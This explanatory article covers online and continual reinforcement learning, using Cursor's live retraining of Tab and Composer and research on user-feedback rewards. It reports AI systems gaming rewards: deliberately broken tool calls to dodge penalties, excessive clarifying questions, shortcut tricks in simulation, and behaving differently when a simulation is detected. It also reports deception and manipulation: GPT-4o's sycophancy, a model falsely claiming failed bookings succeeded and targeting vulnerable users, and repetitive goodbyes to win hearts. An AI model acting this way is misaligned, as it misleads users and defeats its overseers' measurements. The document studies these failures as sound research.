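# Online reinforcement learning for AI systems that must adapt to situations their designers did not anticipate

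## What online and continual reinforcement learning are, and why systems meet situations nobody planned for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behavior so that its scores tend to rise. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go and backgammon, steer balloons through the stratosphere and control the plasma in fusion experiments, and developers of language models use it to improve the models' answers. In almost all of these cases, the program stopped learning before it was put to use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice *train-then-fix*, in which developers train a system, freeze it, and then deploy it in a world that keeps changing.

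Some researchers want systems to keep learning after release. They argue that no designer can prepare a system for everything it will meet. Their approach requires something to keep scoring the system after release. Other developers keep the system frozen and let it adapt through whatever it holds in memory.

### A drive to work

A phone app that picks a commuter's route every morning is an example of an *agent*. Its *environment* is the roads, the other drivers and the commuter. Each morning the app observes things such as the weekday, the weather and a traffic report. Its action is to choose the bridge or the tunnel and whether the commuter should stop for petrol. The *reward* is 1 if the commuter arrives on time and 0 otherwise. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations, such as "on wet Mondays, take the tunnel".

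The agent should consider future rewards as well as the immediate one. Skipping the petrol station earns a 1 today but makes a 0 tomorrow rather likely. The *value* of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, and most researchers make later rewards count for less. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard notation, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, an on-time arrival three mornings away counts for about 0.73.

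A program that has had good results with the bridge will never learn that the tunnel has improved unless it sometimes tries the tunnel. Trying an action to learn about it is called *exploration*. Exploration in a simulator uses only computing time, but after *deployment*, or use in the real setting, it can make the commuter late.

The policy can be a table in a small program, but in a large one a neural network computes the action using adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training changes the weights. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, and a frozen system always runs from the same checkpoint.

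### Online is one thing and continual another

An online learner learns from data that its own current behaviour produces, whereas an offline learner learns from a log of drives that somebody else made. The data are *on-policy* if each update uses only data from the version of the policy being updated. Learning is continual if it is never meant to stop. A Go program that trains by playing against itself learns online, but its makers can end the training once it has mastered the game. If a firm retrains its route program from stored logs every month indefinitely, the program learns continually but offline.

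The distinction matters most for language models, where the word "online" misleads people. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class the usual reinforcement learning of these models as on-policy learning and place it in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from the bulk of its text. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, training updates the weights, and the model writes new answers with the updated weights. This is online learning, but much of it ends before release. Developers later release new versions, but the copy that answers a customer typically learns nothing lasting from that customer.

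### Agents that never settle

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) gives the definition of a continual problem that most of this literature now cites. Informally, a reinforcement learning problem is continual if the best agents never stop learning. The definition does not specify how an agent learns or how hard the learning is.

Abel and colleagues define "stop learning" relative to a set of base policies, which they call a basis. One example is the set of all possible settings of one network's weights. A learning rule moves the agent from one member of the basis to another as experience comes in, so learning looks like a search through the set. Some agents eventually stop learning, meaning that from some moment on they always behave exactly like one member of the basis. A problem is continual, relative to that basis, when none of the agents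 with the best achievable performance ever stops learning. In such a problem, no single member of the basis is optimal.

Whether a problem is continual depends on the choice of basis. Suppose the bridge closes and reopens at unpredictable times, and the basis holds just two policies, "always bridge" and "always tunnel". The best agent has to keep switching, so the problem is continual. If we add the policy "take the bridge unless yesterday's report had it closed", that fixed rule may do as well as any agent can, and the problem is then no longer continual, even though the roads behave as before. Abel and colleagues prove that, outside a special case, some such change of basis always exists. Their defence is that designers do not choose the basis freely, because it is determined by memory, computing power and the network they can build. That is fair, but a frozen network that remembers the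 last few mornings can still be described as either a fixed policy or a learner. Much of the disagreement about whether to update weights is over which description to prefer.

An older definition of continual reinforcement learning is based on the world instead of the best agent. Pan and colleagues, following an earlier survey, define a continual problem as one whose states, actions, rewards and dynamics may all vary with time. In practice, they note, most research narrows this to a sequence of separate tasks. The two definitions differ when the world changes so regularly that a fixed policy with a calendar can handle it, because such a problem fits the older definition but doesn't require continual learning.

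### What a running average gets wrong

A small calculation shows why an agent that stops learning can do badly. Suppose the route program keeps an estimate of the reward for each road, and the bridge has brought the commuter in on time on 1,000 mornings running. Then the city closes a lane, and from that day the bridge makes the commuter late every time. After each drive the program corrects its estimate:

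new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The number α is the *step size*. If the program sets α to 1/n on the nth drive, the estimate is the plain average of every reward so far. After 100 late mornings that average is 1,000/1,100, or 0.91, so the program still rates the bridge highly. If α stays at 0.1, each late morning cuts the estimate by a tenth, and after 100 of them it is 0.9 to the power 100, about 0.00003. Suppose the tunnel has an estimate of 0.7 and the program always takes the road with the higher estimate. The program then changes roads after 429 late mornings if it uses the plain average, and after four if it uses the constant step size.

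A constant step size works less well when nothing changes. Suppose the commuter always has a 50% chance of arriving on time by the bridge. After 1,000 drives, the plain average is typically within 0.016 of the true 0.5, and it keeps getting closer. With α at 0.1, the estimate keeps fluctuating by about 0.11 to either side, because it is only as steady as an average of 19 drives. If the tunnel were worth a steady 0.45, the program would keep switching away from the bridge, even though the bridge is better. A smaller α would reduce the fluctuations, but the program would take longer to detect the closed lane. Choosing the right α therefore requires some guess about how often the world changes.

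Abel and colleagues made the same comparison on a more complex problem. Their agent moved about a grid world whose walls and rewards came from one of ten hidden layouts, and at every step the layout had a 0.001 chance of switching without notice. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that applies the correction above to each pair of situation and action, with the discounted value of the best next action added to the reward. One version kept α at 0.1, and the other shrank it gradually to zero. Over 250 runs, the version with the constant step size earned more reward on average. Abel and colleagues call this unsurprising, and I agree, because they built the environment so that no fixed policy in the basis could be best. The result illustrates the definition but doesn't show how many real problems fit it.

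### A formalism with no way back

Researchers came to think of learning as something that finishes partly because of the mathematics they use. The usual model is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state from the present state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant, so how the agent reached it makes no difference. If these functions stay fixed, then under the usual conditions there is an optimal policy, which no other policy beats, and a learner that has found it has nothing more to learn.

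In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) object less to the model than to the assumptions that accompany it. Proofs and benchmarks commonly assume that the agent can return to any state as often as it needs, either by wandering there or because the experimenter resets the game. This holds in Go, where anyone can replay the same moves, but not for the commuter. Last Tuesday's traffic will not recur, and the commuter has since learned to distrust the program.

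Their replacement is the *history process*. The environment becomes a function that takes the full sequence of past actions and observations, plus the next action, and returns probabilities for the next observation. The agent is a function from the same kind of sequence to probabilities over actions. "State" now means only the agent's summary of its past, which may omit something important. There are no resets, and every history happens once. Calling the whole history "the state" would make the process formally Markov, but no state would ever recur, so guarantees that depend on repeated visits would be of no use.

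The new formalism changes how one judges an agent. Elelimy and colleagues drop the division between training and test phases, treating everything that has happened as training and everything still to come as the test. They also distrust average reward as a score, since an agent that cannot return to its starting point may have a high average only because it happened to drift early into a rewarding part of its environment. They propose *deviation regret*, which measures, roughly, how much better the agent could have done by acting differently in the situations it actually reached. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the proposal. The standard convergence results for reinforcement learning depend on the Markov property, and researchers have yet to work out which weaker guarantees hold without it.

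### Why the world moves

Researchers call changes in the environment, the goals or the other agents *non-stationarity* when they make old experience misleading. Behdin and colleagues name four sources of non-stationarity after deployment.

An agent's own actions can create situations its designers did not anticipate. If 100,000 commuters use a route program and it sends them all to the tunnel, the tunnel jams. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that changes its users' tastes by repeatedly showing them the same sort of thing. The environment's dynamics also change for reasons outside the agent's control, such as seasons, worn machinery, markets and new regulations. Goals change too, usually because people change them. For example, a commuter who takes a job with flexible hours may start to care more about fuel than punctuality. Finally, some situations are new,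 such as a marathon and a burst water main on the same morning, a combination absent from all the training data. Behdin and colleagues also count as novelty rare and very costly events that an agent wrongly treats as impossible.

The list is useful, but its items differ more than they seem to. Read literally, the item on the agent's own actions covers everything, because any action creates a new history in the history formalism, so even a draughts program would qualify. The actions matter only if they change something the policy depends on. Changing goals are a special case for another reason. If the commuter now wants to save fuel but the reward still counts punctual arrivals, an agent that never stops learning will keep getting better at arriving on time. Somebody has to change the reward before the agent can learn to save fuel.

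The expectation that systems will meet novel situations rests on a more general idea, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named the *big world hypothesis* in 2024. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton described the world as "massively more complex than your mind, than any agent", and thought this obvious because the world contains many other agents. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and it does best with one that suits the part of the world it is in now. When it moves to another part, it must learn again. For example, a driver who can remember the streets of only one district has to learn new streets on entering another, even if the city never changes. The hypothesis therefore calls for continual learning even in a stationary world. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Sutton and two co-authors in which an agent that kept adjusting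 outperformed one that converged, even though the environment did not change.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives one of Javed and Sutton's arguments that bigger computers won't eventually catch up with the world: more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, so there is more to model. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) offer a formal argument in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as a small computation running inside a larger one, much as a pattern of cells can run inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by a simple local rule. However large the agent grows, the environment that contains it is larger. In their setting, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal as measured by interactivity, the agent's capacity to keep adapting its behaviour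 by learning new predictions. An agent that has stopped learning would be expected to score badly on that objective, but it differs from the goals of users, such as a commuter who wants to get to work.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also describes the opposing view, the *platonic representation hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that large models trained on enough data converge towards a common representation of reality. If that is right, an agent trained in a rich enough simulated world should be able to use its skills in the real one without further learning. Experiments have not settled either hypothesis, and the big world hypothesis doesn't specify how quickly a frozen policy's performance would decline. The policy might lose one per cent of its performance in a year or fail within days, and monthly retraining would be too slow only in the second case. Sutton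 and Javed have a stake in the answer. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they left the startup Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn in real time on about 20 watts.

### When continual learning is worth having

Behdin and colleagues limit their argument for continued learning to what they call *measurable deployment*, where the agent cannot reach an optimal policy with the capacity, time and data it has, and where a trustworthy reward signal still arrives after release. This excludes a program that already plays perfect checkers, a game researchers solved in 2007, because further learning cannot raise its win rate.

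The second half of that condition excludes many cases. In the factory, instruments can score a robot vacuum cleaner's every run, but in a home, as Behdin and colleagues point out, feedback is sporadic at best. A failing sensor can also corrupt the feedback, and without any reward this kind of learner has nothing to learn from. Behdin and colleagues count click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback that many firms already collect and do not use, which seems too generous. A firm can count clicks accurately without knowing whether its users are better off, and a learner trained to increase clicks may do so without doing what the firm wanted, which is called *reward hacking*. A continual learner has its whole deployment to find such a shortcut.

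Where the condition does hold, performance under train-then-fix starts high and falls as the world drifts away from the training data. When performance becomes unacceptable to the operators, they retrain the system, performance jumps back up, and the decline begins again. Over a long deployment, the graph of performance is a sawtooth curve. The area between this curve and a steady high line is the reward that the operators gave up by waiting to retrain.

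Behdin and colleagues demonstrate the decay with a simple task, the *Rusting Pendulum*. An agent applies torque to swing a hinged rod upright while friction in the hinge grows over a single run of 250,000 steps. One agent kept learning throughout, and every 30,000 steps the experimenters froze a copy of its policy and ran it without further training. On an ordinary pendulum, the frozen copies matched the learner once it had converged. On the rusting one they fell behind, because a policy trained on a loose hinge has not learned the larger torques that a stiff one needs. The trend was the same in 30 repeated runs. The result has two limitations. The reward stayed exact throughout, which is true of few deployed systems, and the policy received only the rod's position and speed, with no record of how the rod had responded to earlier torques. With such a record, a frozen policy might have detected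 the stiffness and applied more torque.

The strongest objection to their position is that periodic retraining already is continual learning. They largely accept this, since retraining is a learning rule like any other. Periodic retraining differs from their ideal in that people decide when to update the system, whereas their preferred agent would decide for itself. Many operators will see human control over updates as an advantage, though it is disputed whether frozen systems are safer. The distinction is clear when retraining happens every year, but close to a matter of taste when it happens every two hours.

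### Memory, notes and weights

A deployed system can store what it learns in its working memory, in notes outside the network, or in its weights. If the commuter tells a route program built on a language model that the bridge is shut, the program could store that fact in any of these places.

The message is now in the model's working memory, the text it can take into account while it computes an answer, so the program recommends the tunnel for the rest of the conversation. This change in behaviour without a change in the weights is called *in-context adaptation*. It works immediately and from a single example, but working memory is finite, and the information is usually lost when the conversation ends. Behdin and colleagues accept that in-context adaptation can in principle count as a continual learning rule, but they leave open whether a limited memory is enough for an agent to explore or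 to trace a late reward back to the action that earned it.

The program could also write "bridge shut until June" to a file and read the file every morning. Hou and colleagues describe a broad shift from models that only look things up to systems that keep a long-term memory across sessions, build libraries of reusable skills and revise their own working instructions. Notes remain after the conversation ends, and a person can read, correct or delete them. The notes help only if the program retrieves the right one at the right time and the frozen network can use it.

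Finally, training can change the weights, so that the program defaults to the tunnel without a reminder. Weights can hold skills that nobody knows how to write down, such as how hard to push against a stiff hinge. Sutton counts only changes to the weights as learning. When his interviewer at Sequoia Capital suggested that today's assistants do learn, through memories and in-context learning, he answered, "Their weights never change." But updating the weights is slower than writing a note, and the result is much harder to inspect. An update can also damage abilities unrelated to bridges, and long training can leave a network less able to learn anything new.

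## Cursor: a coding assistant retrained on its users every few hours

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI. SpaceX bought the company behind it in 2026, as Cursor announced. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, that the product had become Grok Build. The published accounts of its training all use the name Cursor.

Two of Cursor's models have learned from customers at work: Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole requests. Most developers of language models release a new version every few months, whereas Cursor has released new checkpoints of these two several times a day. Each copy's weights still stay fixed while it serves customers, so this is periodic retraining at very short intervals.

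### When Tab should show nothing

Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which comes to more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays its prediction, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and a model that always suggests something will inevitably make some, because the programmer's next step often can't be predicted from the code on the screen.

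GitHub Copilot, a rival product, filtered its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, cite a 2022 finding by Parth Thakkar that Copilot computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and the user's response to the previous suggestion, and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. They guess that the score estimated how likely the user was to accept the suggestion. Cursor's engineers preferred to train the model itself to stop producing unwelcome suggestions, since it already had a far richer representation of the code than 11 features.

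They did this through the reward. Suppose the company wants a suggestion to appear only if the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. The reward can then be 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

When p is 0.4, the average reward for making a suggestion is 0.15, which is better than the 0 for showing nothing. When p is 0.1, the average is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. The options tie when p is 25%, so a policy that maximises this reward will make a suggestion only above that threshold, although it isn't explicitly trained to estimate p. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would move the threshold to 50%. Cursor's actual reward was more complicated because it also accounted for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places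 in the code.

### The policy gradient

Training also needs a rule for turning rewards into changes in the weights. Cursor used a *policy gradient* method, in which the model varies its actions at random and each update makes well-rewarded actions more probable and badly rewarded ones less so. The method rests on a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a) ]

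Here θ stands for all the model's weights. The state s is the programmer's code at the moment of the request, and the action a is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion. R(s, a) is the reward for that action. π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in state s, and J(θ) is the average reward that such a model earns. The symbol ∇ means the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity rises as each weight rises. The left-hand side is therefore the direction in which the engineers should move the weights to raise the average reward.

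On the right, ∇ log π is the direction that makes the action taken more probable. Multiplying by the reward keeps that direction for an accepted suggestion and reverses it for a rejected one, and with Cursor's numbers an acceptance has three times the weight of a rejection. The logarithm corrects for common actions appearing in the data more often than rare ones. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so each instance of a common action counts for less. E is an average over the states that users bring and the actions that the model takes in them.

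Engineers can estimate the right-hand side from ordinary use. The requests supply the states and actions, standard software computes ∇ log π, and the programmer's decision supplies the reward.

A toy model with a single weight illustrates the rule. The weight sets the probability q of showing a suggestion through a logistic function, so the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − q for showing a suggestion and −q for showing nothing. When q is 0.5, an accepted suggestion contributes 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375, a rejected one contributes −0.125, and showing nothing contributes 0. If programmers accept 40% of the suggestions shown, the average contribution per suggestion is 0.4 × 0.375 − 0.6 × 0.125, or 0.075, so training raises q. If they accept only 10%, the average is −0.075, and training lowers q.

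The random variation serves as exploration. Without it, a model that had learned to make no suggestion in some situation would never get feedback showing that programmers' habits had changed. Some customers therefore have to see suggestions that the model rates poorly.

The formula averages over the actions of the model being updated, so the method needs on-policy data. After an update changes the weights, the existing logs describe what the previous version did. Engineers can reweight old data by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, but the correction becomes unreliable as the versions diverge. If the old model made a certain suggestion once in 100 requests and the new one makes it half the time, each old example of that suggestion has to count 50 times, and reweighting is impossible if the old model never made the suggestion, because the logs contain no examples of it.

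Cursor released each updated model to users and collected new decisions to train the next one. Jackson and colleagues report that rolling out a checkpoint and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. If the 400 million daily requests were spread evenly, each step would cover about 25 to 33 million requests.

Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative change, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. In that case, nearly all the gain came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected, which the reward was designed to encourage. The figures don't measure whether the accepted code was any better.

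### A new Composer every five hours

Composer handles larger tasks. A programmer describes what they want, such as a login page, and the agent reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. At each step it makes a *tool call*, a structured request for the surrounding software to do something.

Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, explained why live training cannot replace simulation. In a simulation the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and comparing the attempts gives a precise signal, but a live request allows only one attempt. Live failures also spoil customers' work, while simulated ones only waste some computing time. Finally,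 live training can't produce a model from scratch, because people give feedback only on a model that is already good enough to use.

Training on live use avoids two problems with simulation. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it. Cassano added that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that in simulation it behaves differently, using tricks that earn reward.

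Cursor published an account of its live loop in March 2026. The cycle starts with a checkpoint already in use. Software in the editor records how people respond to it, and the company collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and condenses them into rewards. Training then adjusts all the weights. Engineers run the new version through a set of tests, including the company's CursorBench, to check whether it has become significantly worse than the previous version in some unexpected way. If the results are good, they release the checkpoint behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. The cycle takes about five hours, so the tests have to be quick enough to run several times a day.

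The speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Even then, Jackson and colleagues describe the live reward as noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions before any progress is visible. Stale data would add to this difficulty and make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helped. But waiting for each fresh batch in the live loop leaves processors idle for long stretches, Cassano said. In simulated training, the company instead collects data while updating the weights and tolerates slightly stale data.

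Retraining every five hours may not remain the right schedule. In March, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of proposing an edit. Agents that work alone for several hours will get feedback later and less often, but each response should be more informative because the user will be judging finished work.

To measure the effect, the company ran an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions. With the updated Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. These are also the company's own figures, and it gave no sample sizes or margins of error. The improvement in edits is modest. If 80 edits in 100 had stayed in the codebase before, about 82 would stay afterwards.

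It is also unclear whether the measures are independent of the training. Cursor derives part of its reward from edits, and Cassano described looking for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with the model's output, but he declined to say what the reward for Composer 2 was. If that reward depends on whether edits survive and users complain, the test shows that training improved the measures it was optimizing, but not that it improved the code.

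### Two ways around the reward

Jackson and colleagues are unusually open about what went wrong. In both of their examples, the problem came from how the reward treated actions that produced no code.

Composer sometimes makes an invalid tool call, for instance by getting the format wrong. At first the engineers discarded these examples from the training data. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided the negative reward for a failed attempt. The policy gradient can produce this behavior even if broken calls are never rewarded. Each failed attempt makes Composer less likely to attempt such a task in earnest, and since the probabilities of all actions must sum to one, the total probability of the other actions, including broken calls, rises. The engineers had deliberately given silence a reward of zero in Tab, but here they had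 given broken calls a zero by accident. They fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

The other case was harder to spot, because the behaviour was often desirable. Cursor wants Composer to ask a question before editing when a request is ambiguous. But the reward depended partly on the edits that Composer made, and Composer could not lose reward for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A well-designed reward would at some point have started to penalise further questions, but because of a quirk, this one never did. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the engineers had not noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it.

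### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, since a model can learn to exploit any part of the system, from how data is collected to how the reward is calculated. But they argue that it is harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and are less forgiving than a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. In their view, each attempted hack exposes a flaw in the system, much as a bug report would.

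Cursor argues that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. This is correct but offers little protection, because reward hacking occurs where the reward fails to capture what users want. Cursor's engineers found the problem with clarifying questions through monitoring, and they had to be watching a quantity other than the total reward to see it.

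Engineers can monitor a simulation too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature whose code had been removed from a project. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the missing function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. The company caught both tricks with its monitoring tools, with no users involved.

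Code gives users more evidence of quality than most products do, because they can run it. An edit that stays in the codebase has survived at least some use, but it may also have stayed because nobody checked it. One developer, commenting on Hacker News about the five-hour loop, said people may accept some suggestions only because correcting them is more work, which would favour code that is nearly right over code that is right. Another wanted the signal to include whether the code was still running two months later and how many incidents it had caused, but a five-hour loop cannot wait that long. Neither comment is backed by data, but *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) also describes verification as the growing bottleneck in AI-assisted programming.

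Conversation offers fewer such checks, and in April 2025 OpenAI found that user approval could be a poor guide there. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it markedly *sycophantic*, or eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes responses that validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings were one suspected cause among several, though a plausible one, since users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

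Before release, users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model, and the offline test results also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

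This was one of a handful of major, discrete updates in a year, while Cursor's loop is live. It is still relevant to Cursor's claim because the A/B test relied on the same kind of evidence and gave a misleading result. Speed also matters, because a five-hour loop could release about ten more checkpoints between Friday evening and Sunday night, each trained on users' reactions to the one before.

### Models that learn to manipulate the people who reward them

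Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what such training could do if it went further, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, talk with users simulated by other language models. The simulated users gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the researchers updated the model on these ratings, and the updated model held the next round of conversations.

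In one group of conversations, the model tried to make a booking, such as a flight, and its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, and over training it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it tried to talk the user out of the trip. Users of agents such as Composer are in a similar position, since they rarely check every step.

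The model also learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though training could find them only through random variation in the model's answers.

In a further experiment, Williams and colleagues had only a minority of users reward harmful encouragement. The background text for those users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these vulnerable users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and behaved badly only with them. Someone reading 50 conversations at random would expect to find just one with a vulnerable user, and the problem would not show up in average satisfaction, the sort of figure an A/B test reports.

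Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but raised the model's scores on safety tests, which could give false reassurance. Using another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

The experiments used one small model from 2024 and artificial users, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. The gullibility labels were probably easier to read than the cues in a real conversation. The experiments show that this kind of reward can teach targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it does so in products.

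Later work has tested the incentive on real users, with milder results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models for Meta's chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, hearts that users can attach to messages. Users gave hearts to about one message in 1,000. The team trained a separate model to predict them, and its average prediction for each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate. They then trained three versions that differed only in how much weight the reward gave this prediction alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

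With the heaviest weight, hearts rose by 28%, from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,280. The chatbot became more cheerful and also said goodbye more often, with the share of responses containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing the word were twice as likely as the average to receive one. In some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn to a user who had shown no sign of leaving. Its score from a model trained on experts' judgements of helpfulness fell by 16%.

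This is close to a direct test of the idea that users make cheating hard to sustain, and the result counts against it. Real users gave the most hearts to the version with the most visible hacking. The predictor forecast hearts well, but hearts measured something narrower than the usefulness of an answer. The researchers found the goodbyes by reading the output. A lighter weight on hearts gave 9.7% more of them with a 4% loss in helpfulness and no repetitive goodbyes, but the researchers had to try several weights to find it.

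*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a conversational system in production, reports a more cautious approach. It found that predictors of users' ratings were unsuitable as direct targets for online reinforcement learning. People gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often skipped it after a clarifying question, so the predictors favoured long answers over questions. Cursor's reward, by contrast, had led to too many questions. The developers of the conversational system used the predictors only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers before training, where a bias in them does less damage.

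### Learning from what users write

A thumbs-down or a deleted edit provides only a single score for training. After a task with hundreds of tool calls, that score gives almost no information about which call was the mistake, a problem known as *credit assignment*. Users often explain the mistake in their next message, and several methods published in 2026 train on that explanation instead of a score.

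Cursor used a version of this idea for Composer 2.5, constructing the hints itself. Suppose the model calls a tool that does not exist, receives the error "Tool not found", and goes on to finish the task. The mistake will barely affect the final reward. The engineers therefore insert a hint listing the available tools just before the bad call and compute what the model would have done with it. Training then moves the probabilities of the model without the hint (the student) towards those of the same model with the hint (the teacher), for that turn only. Training a model to imitate another's probabilities is called *distillation*, or *self-distillation* when both are the same model.

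Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, take the hint from the user. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been YES or NO only. The method then shows the model the complaint along with the original question and measures how probable each token of the original answer has become. The score of the token in position i, its *advantage*, is

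Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

where x is the conversation up to the answer, o is the user's reply, yᵢ is the token and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before it. If the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 without the complaint and 0.06 with it, its advantage is the natural logarithm of 0.1, about −2.3, and training makes the comma less likely. The word "YES" itself can have a positive advantage. These advantages take the place of R in the policy gradient, so that each token gets its own reward and nobody has to rate the answer.

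They trained four small models on 14,000 logged conversations between real people and chatbots. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures, including from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test and from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test that compares the quality of answers. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on the quality test but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the data were off-policy. This part of the work showed that old conversations contain a usable signal, but it did not test a live loop.

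Users' written replies carry more precise information than thumbs-up ratings, but they come from the same people. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method implicitly maximises the hidden reward function of the user in the conversation. The method has no built-in defence against sycophancy, so if that user dislikes contradiction and says so, it will teach the model to agree.

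*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the precision helps by comparing several ways of learning during use. The defending model, again Qwen3-8B, had to obey a set of complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them and adapted its attacks as the defender improved. Without learning, the defender succeeded in 27.2% of cases. After 100 scenarios, two methods that learned from numerical scores reached 43.9% and 49.0%, and self-distillation from text feedback reached 75.2%. In-context adaptation from earlier examples reached 24.1%, slightly worse than no adaptation. This is a prototype tested on one small model, and a larger one might use the examples better.

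The same experiments suggest that training data need not always be on-policy. Fallah and colleagues reused stored conversations, correcting for how the policy had changed since. With one of the score-based methods, reusing conversations over as many as 25 updates improved the results, but reusing them over 50 made training unstable. Self-distillation remained stable at 50. A system with far fewer users than Cursor could therefore learn more from each interaction, within limits.

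*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, describes a method that trains a model using lessons it writes from its own experience. The model first acts in its environment and receives only text in return, such as a message that a move was illegal. It then reads the records of its attempts and builds up a list of general lessons. Next, the model with the lessons in view acts as teacher, and a copy without them is trained to answer more like the teacher. The updated model goes back into use, collects new experience, and the cycle repeats. The training servers need the records but no access to the user's environment, and no step requires a reward.

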